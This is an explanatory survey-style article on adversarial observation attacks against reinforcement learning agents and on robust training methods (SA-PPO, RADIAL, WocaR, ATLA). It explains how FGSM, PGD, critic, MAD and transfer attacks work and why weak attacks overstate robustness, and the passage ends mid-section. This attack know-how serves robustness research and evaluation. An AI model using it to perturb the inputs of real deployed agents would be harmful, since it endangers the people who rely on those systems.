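# Testing the claimed robustness of reinforcement learning agents with transfer and black-box attacks

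## Observation attacks and what a claim of robustness says

An observation attack deliberately changes what a trained reinforcement learning agent observes without changing the environment itself, so the agent acts on false information. Since 2017, researchers have shown that such changes, often too small for a person to notice, can ruin the performance of agents that play video games or control simulated robots. Researchers also claim that several training methods produce agents that withstand these attacks; the best known are state-adversarial PPO (SA-PPO), RADIAL and worst-case-aware training (WocaR). The usual evidence for such a claim is that an agent kept its score when attacked. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's robustness.

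### Policies, returns and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, using rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment gives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π, maps each observation to an action or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

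The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q-value for every action and takes the action with the highest one, which suits games with a handful of joystick moves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. After the agent plays a batch of episodes, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. PPO can also handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. It trains a second network alongside the policy, called the critic, which estimates the expected return from a state.

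### The true state and the observed one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor. The SA-MDP adds an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with ν(s), and a perturbation set B(s) of all the states the adversary may substitute for s. The agent picks its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the reward and next state depend on the true s. In their example, a car with a faulty GPS reading drives into a wall because it follows a route that is sensible only from the position the GPS reports.

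For a fixed policy there is a strongest adversary, and the value V(s) that remains to the agent under it satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

The false observation ŝ affects only the policy; the transition probabilities p and the reward R still depend on the true state s. Because of the term γV(s′), the adversary looks ahead, so it will forgo causing a bad action now if a different action leads to a worse outcome later. In an environment with few states, a computer can find the exact worst case by repeatedly trying every ŝ in every state until the values converge. This method doesn't work for a robot whose observation is a vector of real numbers, because there are too many possible values of ŝ to try.

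A toy environment in the same paper has three states and two actions, and the adversary may show any state as any other. Without an adversary, the best policy earns a discounted return of 100 from every starting state. Under the strongest adversary, the same policy earns 0, because the adversary can always provoke the wrong action. A policy that chooses between the two actions by coin flip earns 50 with or without the adversary, because its actions don't depend on the observed state. A policy can therefore be unaffected by attack and still perform poorly, which is one reason to read an agent's natural reward (its average episode reward without an attack) next to any figure for its reward under attack. The example also shows that an SA-MDP need not have a best policy. Always choosing the first action earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, and under attack no policy does at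 least as well as all others from every starting state.

In experiments, B(s) is usually an ℓ∞ ball, so the attacker may change every coordinate of the observation at once, each by no more than a budget ε. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues set ε = 0.075 on normalised (rescaled) observations. Their experiments with another algorithm, DDPG, use the same budget for Hopper and scale each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the attacker may shift a joint angle or a velocity by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation. For Atari games, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1, they set ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual 8-bit scale.

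The same ε can describe very different attackers, so it means little without a statement of whether it limits each step or the whole episode. The budgets above renew at every step, whereas *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) gives the attacker one ε for the whole episode. If that attacker's perturbation is measured in the ℓ2 norm and spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each step gets about ε/32.

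### What the attacker has to know

Every observation attacker must be able to change the inputs of the agent under attack, called the victim. Attackers differ in what they know about the victim.

A white-box attacker has the victim's parameters and normally uses them to compute gradients, to find the change in the observation that moves the network's output most. A black-box attacker uses neither the victim's parameters nor its gradients. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker uses gradients to compute a perturbation on a surrogate, another policy for the same task, and then gives the perturbed observation to the victim. The attacker can train the surrogate in the same environment without any access to the victim, or can build it by copying the victim's behaviour, as in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019).

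Other black-box attacks need access to the victim itself. An attacker who can query the victim may try many slightly different observations and use the changes in output to estimate a useful direction for the perturbation. A learned adversary is a policy trained with reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return. To train it, the attacker has to run the victim for many episodes and see the rewards, which is a lot of access for a black-box attack. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, also lists a grey-box class, but an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training recipe and does not use its parameters is still a black-box attacker by the definition above.

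In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave the first thorough evidence that perturbations transfer between deep reinforcement learning policies. They trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN, TRPO and A3C. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes one gradient and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign at that pixel. In the white-box setting, ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. That shift is smaller than one 8-bit brightness step, so the altered picture becomes identical to the original when saved as an ordinary image.

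Huang and colleagues then tested attackers who had no access to the victim's network. In the first case, the attacker knew the environment, the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, and lacked only the random starting weights. In the second, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but in most games a surrogate trained with a different algorithm still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger budgets.

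A few weeks before Huang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had found in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that over 70% of perturbations transferred from one Pong DQN to another. However, they counted effects on 100 sampled observations, and the second network had learned from the same stored experience as the first. Huang and colleagues measured return over whole episodes, which is the quantity a claim of robustness concerns. None of the victim agents in either study had been trained to resist attacks, so the results show that transfer is possible but not whether it works on an agent with a defence.

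### An attack bounds the worst case from one side only

Write W for the worst case, the expected return of a policy under the strongest adversary that stays inside B(s). Any particular attack inside B(s) is one candidate for that adversary, so the expected return under it is at least W. The robust reward that a paper prints, meaning the average episode reward under a stated attack, is therefore an upper estimate of W. (It is also an average over a limited number of episodes, so it carries sampling error.) A certificate works from below: it is a proof that, for a stated perturbation set, an action cannot change or the reward cannot fall under some bound. When the certificate concerns reward,

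certified reward ≤ W ≤ expected reward under any attack tried.

A better attack can only bring the right-hand figure down. A weak one leaves it high, and the defence gets the credit.

The Hopper results of Zhang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes at ε = 0.075. SA-PPO can use SGLD or convex relaxation to approximate the worst perturbation during training.

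| Agent | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167.6 | 2915.2 | 1799.0 | 1505.2 | 779.4 |
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3523.1 | 3080.2 | 3665.5 | 2996.6 | 1403.3 |
| SA-PPO (convex) | 3704.1 | 3708.7 | 3698.4 | 3443.1 | 1235.8 |

The random attack perturbs the observation at random. The critic attack uses the critic that PPO trained to choose the direction of the perturbation. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack perturbs the observation to move the agent's action as far as possible from the original one. Robust Sarsa trains a new Q-function for the finished policy and searches for the observation that leads the agent to take the action with the lowest Q-value.

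Judged by the critic attack alone, the SGLD agent would look invulnerable, because it scored higher with the attack than without it. Robust Sarsa, with the same budget, cut its reward by 60%. The critic attack fails here partly because it optimizes the wrong objective. PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so the attack finds an observation that would indicate a low-value state if it were true, but the action the agent takes in response may still be good in the true state.

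Weak attacks can also put defences in the wrong order. The convex agent does better than the SGLD agent under MAD but worse under Robust Sarsa. Each row is a single trained agent, so the gap of about 170 points is weak evidence, but the reversal is a reason not to rank methods by whichever attack is at hand. SA-PPO keeps more reward than plain PPO in every column. The table cannot give W, because 1403.3 is only the lowest reward these attacks had produced for that agent. A year later, Zhang and Chen (2021) reported in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that a learned adversary was much stronger than earlier attacks.

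Weak attacks had already made some image classifiers look more robust than they were. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and its loss under a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack. When they tested published defences with gradient-free attacks, one denoising defence fell from 75% accuracy under its original evaluation to 0%, and another, PixelDefend, fell from 75% to under 10%. But adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, dropped only slightly below its original 47%. Uesato and colleagues studied classifiers but remark that the ideas extend naturally to reinforcement learning.

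They also suggest that it is better to ask whether an attack would have found damaging inputs if the model had any. This question applies to transfer attacks too. One classifier in their study lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turns the question into a test. The evaluator builds a modified version of the defence that is vulnerable by construction and runs the original attack on it. If the attack also fails there, its failure on the real defence is no evidence of robustness.

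### What a certificate adds

Two Pong agents from Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference. Both are DQNs trained for robustness, and both have a robust reward of 21, the maximum, under a ten-step gradient attack with ε = 1/255. For the agent trained with convex relaxation, computed bounds on the network's outputs prove, at every frame played, that no observation in B(s) changes the action. The game therefore cannot change either, so the proof also covers the score, at least from the starting positions tested. For the other agent, the same calculation does not prove this at any frame, but the agent may still be robust because the bounds may be too loose to show it.

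RoadRunner is harder to certify than Pong. The calculation certified 47.5% of the best agent's actions in RoadRunner, although the gradient attacks did not lower that agent's score. A proof about reward must cover every possible continuation from each state where the action might change, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of such states. For robots with continuous actions, the method limits how far an action can move but does not directly limit how much reward the robot loses as a result.

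Most certificates on reward concern smoothed agents, which add random noise to the observation before acting on it. *CROP* (2021) derives lower bounds on the expected return of such agents and on its percentiles. Li and colleagues want these bounds because new attacks keep defeating defences, and a proven lower bound would end that cycle. The bound would hold only for the smoothed agent and the stated perturbation set.

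The robustness claims for SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR rest mostly on the other kind of evidence, that the agents keep their reward under the attacks reported in their papers. Further attacks can help show whether that robustness is real if they do not share the weaknesses of the earlier ones. When a new attack succeeds, the reason matters. The earlier attacks may have failed because of gradient masking, where the victim's gradients do not lead to damaging perturbations even though some exist within the budget. They may also have optimized the wrong objective, as the critic attack did on Hopper. Or the new attack may have produced observations outside B(s), in which case it has found a real weakness in the agent but has not contradicted the claim.

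## How the robust training methods work

The simplest way to make an agent robust is to attack it during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Hopper as a baseline, and it ruined the agent. A PPO agent that faced the critic attack in half of its training steps earned 174 without an attack, and one that faced it in every step earned 6, compared with 3,168 for plain PPO. SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR work differently. The agent plays its training episodes without an attack, and an extra term goes into the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

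total loss = standard loss + κ × robustness term.

The weight κ controls the tradeoff between natural reward and robustness. The robustness term depends on the worst observation in B(s), which takes too much computation to find exactly for a neural network, so each method approximates it. Some approximations overestimate what an attacker can do, and others underestimate it. An agent trained with an approximation can therefore still be vulnerable to actual attacks.

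### SA-PPO and SA-DQN

SA-PPO penalises a policy for acting differently on different observations in B(s). The justification is a theorem about total variation distance, D_TV, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. For any policy π, the value that the strongest adversary can take away is at most

α × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

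where α depends on γ and on the largest possible reward but not on π. A policy that acts almost identically across B(s) can therefore lose little. The coin-flipping policy in the three-state example is the extreme case.

In continuous control, PPO draws each action from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs its mean μ(s), and its covariance C is the same in every state. Total variation is awkward to compute for such distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which bounds it from above and has a simple formula here. The penalty is half the sum, over the states in the batch, of

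max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

For a robot with one joint, a state adds half the square of the shift in the mean action to the penalty, with the shift measured in standard deviations. If an attacker can shift the mean force by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the shift is 0.4 standard deviations, and the state adds ½ × 0.4² = 0.08.

In each round of training, the agent plays a batch of episodes without an attack, a solver estimates the maximum above for each state in the batch, and the optimiser then lowers the PPO loss plus κ times the penalty. The theorem concerns the worst of all possible states, but for practical reasons Zhang and colleagues apply the penalty only to the states that the agent visited.

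A DQN has no action probabilities to compare, so SA-DQN tries to keep the action with the highest Q-value on top. If a* is the best action for the true state s, each state contributes

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c },

where c is a small positive constant. The inner difference is positive if some observation in B(s) lifts another action above a*. Once a* leads by at least c on every observation in B(s), the term stays at −c and has no further effect on training.

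Neither penalty depends on the consequences of a changed action. The SA-DQN loss rises in the same way whether the change does not reduce the agent's reward or ends the game.

### Bounds on a network's output

Both penalties contain a maximum over B(s), often called the inner maximisation. One method of handling it computes an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can give for observations in B(s), then trains on the worst end of that interval. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the interval layer by layer.

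For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the observation x = (0.5, 0.2), it outputs 0.8. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anywhere in [0.1, 0.3]. The smallest value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1]. For a whole layer with weights W, the centres of the intervals pass through the layer as usual, and their half-widths are multiplied by the absolute values of W. For the neuron above, this gives a half-width of 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

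These bounds are exact for one neuron but become loose when neurons share inputs. Suppose a second neuron, ReLU(2x₁), has an output in [0.8, 1.2], and the next layer subtracts the first neuron from the second. The difference is exactly x₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.3]. IBP gives [0.8 − 1.1, 1.2 − 0.5] = [−0.3, 0.7], which is five times as wide, because it combines the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other, although no single observation produces both. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

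Convex relaxation reduces the error by tracking how each neuron depends on the inputs. A common version encloses every neuron between two linear functions, so shared terms can cancel. In the example, 2x₁ cancels and the bounds are exact. The bounds become loose where the input to a ReLU can be negative or positive, because straight lines cannot follow the bend at zero. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. Zhang and colleagues combine IBP with a backward pass of this kind. It takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. They avoid IBP alone because other researchers had reported that training with its loose bounds was unstable.

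Training the agent to lower an upper bound also limits the true maximum, which can never exceed the bound. But this training also penalizes the agent for changes in its output that no attacker could cause, which may make it more cautious than it needs to be. The Atari results show signs of this in Freeway, where SA-DQN trained with bounds earned a reward of 30.0 without an attack, compared with 33.9 for a version trained with gradients. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with bounds earned the higher reward without an attack, 44,638 against 34,032.

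### Gradient steps in place of bounds

The alternative is to search for a bad observation and train on whatever the search finds. For SA-PPO, ordinary gradient ascent cannot even start. At ŝ = s the two mean actions are equal, so the penalty is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

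ŝ ← projection onto B(s) of [ŝ + step size × gradient of the penalty + noise].

The noise moves ŝ away from s, so the gradient can then increase the penalty. Ten steps were enough in the experiments. SA-DQN has a similar variant that uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the result back into B(s) whenever a step leaves it.

A search like this finds one observation in B(s), and the penalty there can be far below the maximum. Training can therefore reduce the measured penalty in two ways. The policy's output can come to vary less over all of B(s), which is the aim, or the policy can change so that ten noisy steps from s end at a harmless observation while a damaging one remains elsewhere in B(s). The second would happen with a policy that is flat around s and changes sharply near the edge of the ball. Because the loss is equally low in both cases,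 the objective does not prevent gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing agents trained in the two ways. The table shows the lowest reward under any of the attacks they ran on the robots, and the reward under ten-step PGD in the games.

| Task | Trained with gradient steps | Trained with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1403.3 | 1224.2 |
| Walker2d | 2468.4 | 2076.1 |
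| Humanoid | 6073.8 | 4690.3 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1006.0 | 1232.4 |
| RoadRunner | 20402.0 | 44732.0 |

In three of the four games, PGD still did substantial damage to agents that had trained on PGD, so training had not made those gradient steps fail. On the robots, the agents trained with SGLD look better than the agents trained with bounds, but the comparison doesn't show why. The bounds may have been too loose and made the agents trained with them too cautious, or the SGLD agents may partly mask their gradients. Masking would also weaken the strongest attacks in these tests, Robust Sarsa alone or combined with MAD, because they too compute gradients through the victim's policy. Any masking on Hopper was incomplete, since Robust Sarsa still found damaging observations there. These results neither show nor rule out that SGLD training teaches a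 policy to defeat gradient steps. A direct test would attack both kinds of agent without using their gradients and check whether the SGLD agents lose their lead.

The MAD results need care because MAD uses SGLD to maximise the same quantity that SA-PPO penalises. The SGLD agent kept most of its reward on Hopper under MAD, but it had faced almost the same search throughout training.

### RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, give more weight to changes that matter for reward. RADIAL minimises

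κ × standard loss + (1 − κ) × adversarial loss,

so κ is the weight on the standard loss here, and κ = 1 gives ordinary training. The adversarial loss differs between versions. People often describe RADIAL as training on an upper bound on the loss under perturbation, but in the main experiments this is true only of RADIAL-PPO.

Ordinary PPO divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. RADIAL-PPO replaces the new probability with the lowest probability that the bounds allow for any observation in B(s) if the advantage is positive, and with the highest if it is negative. (For continuous actions, these are probability densities.) The resulting loss is at least as high as the PPO loss on any observation in B(s).

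Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and both policies choose it with probability 0.5. The ratio is 1, and the ordinary loss is −2. If the bounds allow the probability to fall to 0.3 somewhere in B(s), the ratio becomes 0.6 and the adversarial loss is −1.2. To lower that loss, training must raise the lowest probability the bounds allow. An action whose advantage is close to zero adds almost nothing to the loss, even if its probability can change a lot.

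RADIAL-DQN penalises overlap between the intervals for different actions. Write Q̲ and Q̄ for the lower and upper bounds on a Q-value over B(s). If the agent took action a, every other action y contributes

max(0, Q(s,a) − Q(s,y)) × max(0, Q̄(s,y) − Q̲(s,a) + margin).

The first factor is large when switching from a to y would lose a lot of value, and the margin is half of that factor. Suppose moving up is worth 5 and moving down is worth 3, and the bounds are [4, 6] for up and [2, 4] for down. No observation in B(s) can make down look better than up. The pair still contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the loss, because the margin is 1 and there is no gap between the intervals. RADIAL-A3C applies the same idea to the outputs of a policy network. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the upper-bound loss on DQN and A3C but found that penalising overlap worked better. The overlap loss does not work for continuous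 actions.

All these versions use plain IBP because it is fast. Training RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. Oikarinen and colleagues trained the Atari agents with ε = 1/255, as Zhang and colleagues had. For Walker2d they used 0.075 instead of 0.05, so an attack with the usual budget of 0.05 stays well inside the set this agent trained on.

### WocaR

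The advantages and Q-values in RADIAL's loss don't account for attacks later in the episode. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that this misses part of the danger. In their example, an agent can walk home by two routes, one of which passes a bomb. The routes are equally good without an attack. Under attack, a regularised network may change its action only slightly, but next to the bomb a slight change is enough to destroy the agent, so a robust policy would take the other route.

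Worst-case-aware training therefore estimates the value of each action on the assumption that attacks will continue. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that an attacker can induce in state s, meaning every action that the policy takes on some observation in B(s). The worst-case action value satisfies

Q_wc(s,a) = expected value of [R(s,a) + γ × min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′,a′)].

Suppose going left in s′ is worth 10, going right is worth −50, and the agent would normally go left. The minimum is 10 if no observation in B(s′) makes the agent go right, but −50 if even one does, and this lowers the value of every action that leads to s′. The agent can respond by making its choice in s′ more stable or by staying away from s′.

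WocaR trains three things together:

- A second critic learns Q_wc from transitions that the agent has already stored, so the method needs no extra episodes.
- A policy loss raises the probability of actions with a high Q_wc.
- A penalty like SA-PPO's keeps the policy's output stable over B(s). It gives each state a weight equal to the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters.

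The policy's training loss is the standard loss plus weighted versions of the last two terms. When Liang and colleagues removed the stability penalty, the agent became less robust on Hopper. If an attacker can push a policy into many different actions, its A_adv is large, which directly lowers its worst-case values.

Liang and colleagues use convex relaxation to find A_adv. The resulting bounds include every action an attacker can induce, but may also include some that no attacker can. Including extra actions can only lower the minimum, so in theory Q_wc is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. The trained critic's estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. With continuous actions, the method searches for the minimum using 50 steps of gradient descent, and the value is too high if the search stops before reaching it. The critic is also a neural network, so it has approximation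 errors. Liang and colleagues compared its estimates with the reward under PA-AD, a strong learned adversary, and found that the two rose and fell together during training. Because training normalises the rewards, the two are on different scales, so the comparison cannot show whether the estimate stays below the real reward.

The gradient search in WocaR also differs from the one in SGLD training because it searches over actions and follows the critic's gradient. Misleading gradients in the policy therefore give it no advantage in this step.

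### ATLA and PA-ATLA

Zhang and Chen's ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries) also trains the agent under attack, but it replaces the critic attack with an adversary that learns alongside the agent. The adversary first trains against a fixed agent. Then the agent trains while the adversary perturbs its observations, and the cycle repeats. PA-ATLA is a later version that uses PA-AD as its adversary.

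This loop handles long-term consequences without any bounds, because the adversary's objective is the agent's return over the whole episode. But the agent trains only against the adversaries it meets. Liang and colleagues point out that a reinforcement learning adversary may not find the worst attack, so the agent's reward under it can overestimate the worst-case reward. They also report that the extra episodes for the adversary roughly double the amount of training. Their PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d learned to hop on one leg, while their WocaR agent learned to lower its body. They interpret the hopping as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns a single behaviour and the interpretation comes from the designers of WocaR, a competing method.

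According to Liang and colleagues, ATLA's adversary treats the agent as a black box, so the agent cannot defeat it simply by having gradients that are useless to an attacker. PA-AD uses the victim's parameters, so agents trained with PA-ATLA have more opportunity to defeat their adversary this way.

### What each method trains on

The table lists the attack or bound that each method uses during training. "Too strong" means the approximation can include effects that no attacker in B(s) could produce, and "too weak" means it can miss effects that such an attacker could produce.

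| Method | What training minimises | Stand-in for the worst attack | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO (convex) | PPO loss + largest shift in the mean action | Convex-relaxation bounds | Too strong |
| SA-PPO (SGLD) | Same | Ten noisy gradient steps through the policy | Too weak |
| SA-DQN (convex) | DQN loss + largest lead of another action over the best one | Convex-relaxation bounds | Too strong |
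| SA-DQN (PGD) | Same | Projected gradient descent | Too weak |
| RADIAL-PPO | PPO loss + PPO loss with pessimistic probabilities | IBP bounds | Too strong |
| RADIAL-DQN, RADIAL-A3C | Standard loss + costly overlap between actions | IBP bounds | Too strong |
| WocaR-DQN | DQN loss − worst-case action value + weighted stability penalty | Bounds on the actions an attacker can induce | Too strong, apart from critic error |
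| WocaR-PPO | Same, with the PPO loss | Same bounds, then 50 gradient steps on the critic | Either |
| ATLA-PPO | PPO loss on attacked episodes | Learned adversary without the victim's parameters | Too weak |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | Same | PA-AD, a learned adversary with the victim's parameters | Too weak |

### A common account of the three penalties

The designers of SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR gave three separate justifications for their methods. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive all three from one quantity, the gap between a policy's expected return without an attack and its return under the strongest one. Let D be the average total variation distance between the policy's normal actions and its actions under attack. Their bounds are

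- SA: gap ≤ α × D
- RADIAL: gap ≤ −A₁/(1 − γ) + α′ × D
- WocaR: gap ≤ −A₂/(1 − γ) + 2α × D

RADIAL-PPO raises A₁, the average ordinary advantage of the actions the agent takes under attack. WocaR raises A₂, the average worst-case advantage of the actions the agent takes without an attack. The constants α and α′ depend on γ and the size of rewards and advantages.

The new SA bound corrects the original proof, which left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and so made the constant α too small. For γ = 0.99, the correction raises α from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward, which makes almost no difference in practice. More usefully, the new bound redefines D as an average over the states that the policy visits without an attack. SA-PPO had always penalised those states, and the new bound shows that this is theoretically sound.

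The bound is still too loose to be a useful guarantee. For γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100 times the largest reward, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 times that reward. The SA bound is tighter than this only if D is below 0.01. It gives reason to expect that a lower penalty helps, but it is of little use for estimating how much reward a particular agent can lose.

D appears in all three bounds. Andam and colleagues say this explains why adding the SA penalty to other methods makes them more robust, a pattern researchers had already noticed. The explanation is more convincing for RADIAL than for WocaR. By a standard identity, A₂/(1 − γ) equals the gap itself, so the WocaR bound becomes "the gap is at most 2α × D minus the gap", which is the SA bound rearranged. Andam and colleagues derive a version of it in their appendix by doubling the SA bound and subtracting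 the gap from both sides. The WocaR bound is correct, but it gives no separate reason to combine the two methods.

The experiments are better evidence for the combination. Andam and colleagues trained PPO agents for three simulated robots and tested each method on each robot against 2,328 learned attackers of three types. The table gives the lowest return across the three types.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
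|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 3795.7 | 1128.5 | 400.9 |
| RADIAL | 4028.1 | 858.6 | 543.3 |
| RADIAL + SA | 4613.6 | 1053.6 | 3977.2 |
| WocaR | −88.8 | 595.9 | 184.9 |
| WocaR + SA | 4396.7 | 1150.7 | 4444.1 |

Adding the SA penalty raised the lowest return in all six comparisons. Some gains are small relative to the spread between episodes. For example, RADIAL gained 195 points on Hopper, where the combined agent's returns had a standard deviation of roughly 900. Each figure also comes from a single agent, which Andam and colleagues picked from a larger group for its performance under attack.

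Andam and colleagues define WocaR by its worst-case value term alone, but the method that Liang and colleagues published also includes a weighted version of the SA penalty. The plain WocaR row is therefore not a fair test of the published method, and "WocaR + SA" is a closer match. Two agents that could both be called WocaR had returns of 185 and 4,444 on Walker2d, so an attack result means little unless the reader knows the exact loss the agent trained on.

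Andam and colleagues also treat the weight κ as a Lagrange multiplier, which in constrained optimisation sets how heavily breaking a constraint is penalised. The solver raises the multiplier while the constraint is broken and lowers it otherwise. Designers have usually fixed κ before training and chosen its value by trial. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tried six values between 0.003 and 1 for SA-PPO. Andam and colleagues instead set the largest loss of return they will tolerate, as a share of the return without an attack, and adjust κ during training. They call these methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint".

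The best RaC agent's lowest returns were 4,802 on HalfCheetah, 1,487 on Hopper and 4,644 on Walker2d, all higher than those of any agent in the table above. The tolerance is not a guarantee, though. To make training practical, Andam and colleagues drop some terms from the bounds, estimate the largest reward from the current batch and rescale the gradients. On Hopper, the version that uses the SA bound had a tolerance of 20%, but its return fell 53% under attack, from 2,276 to 1,074. The comparison is rough because the constraint applies to discounted returns and these figures are episode totals, but the loss is far larger than a 20% tolerance suggests.

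## How gradient attacks on a policy work, and how they fail

Every attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on their agents, apart from random noise, follows a gradient. In a gradient attack, the attacker chooses an objective, which is a quantity to raise or lower, and uses its derivatives to work out how to change the observation. The attack can fail because the objective has little to do with the return, or because the derivatives are useless even though B(s) contains observations that would ruin the agent's performance.

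### FGSM and PGD

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier raises its loss on the correct label. Observations have no correct label, so the attacker substitutes a*, the action that the policy would take on the true observation s. The usual loss is cross-entropy,

J(ŝ, a*) = −log p(a*|ŝ),

where p(a*|ŝ) is the probability of a* when the agent observes ŝ. A DQN has Q-values in place of probabilities, so the attacker first converts them with a softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to 1.

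The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

ŝ = s + ε × sign(∇ₛ J(s, a*)).

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it treats the loss as linear near the observation s. Under this approximation, a small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, where g is the gradient. If no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in size, g·δ is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For an observation of 10,000 pixels, each with a gradient of size 0.02, a budget of 1/255 raises the loss by about 0.8, although each pixel moves by only one brightness level. FGSM works if the approximation holds out to ε, but if the loss curves before then, the step can land on a harmless observation.

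PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

ŝ ← projection onto B(s) of [ŝ + η × sign(∇ J(ŝ, a*))].

Ten steps of PGD with ε = 1/255 lowered the score of Zhang and colleagues' plain DQN from 21 to −21 in Pong, the best and worst possible scores, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Their attack starts at s, and the usual step size they give for K steps is η = ε/K, so a coordinate reaches the edge of B(s) only if its gradient never changes sign. If one step in ten is reversed, the coordinate ends at 0.8ε.

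They also ran 50 steps against their SA-DQN agents trained with convex relaxation, and the rewards fell no further than they had with ten. This is some evidence that ten steps were enough. But if the step size followed the same rule, the longer attack took smaller steps from the same starting point and could get no further from it than the shorter one. Larger steps from several random starting points would have searched more of B(s).

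The loss J rises whenever a* becomes less likely. It has no term for which action replaces a* or how much return the agent loses by switching.

### Objectives for attacks on robots

The simulated robots have continuous actions, so an attacker cannot push the agent from one action on a list to another. The attacks of Zhang and colleagues instead use either an estimate of value or a measure of how far the action moves.

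The critic attack searches for an observation that makes the agent take a low-value action:

ŝ ← projection onto B(s) of [ŝ − η × ∇ Q(s, π(ŝ))].

The attack should use the Q-value at the true state, Q(s, π(ŝ)), because the false observation ŝ changes only the agent's action. An earlier version followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the value the action would have if the false observation were true. Zhang and colleagues corrected this and found the new form more successful. The corrected attack still depends on the critic from the agent's training, and that critic may be inaccurate and its gradients may be misleading.

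PPO's critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so for PPO agents Zhang and colleagues minimised V(ŝ) over B(s). This objective does not include the policy, so two agents with the same critic would receive the same false observation in a given state, even if one kept walking and the other fell over.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It searches B(s) for the observation that maximises the quantity SA-PPO penalises,

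(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

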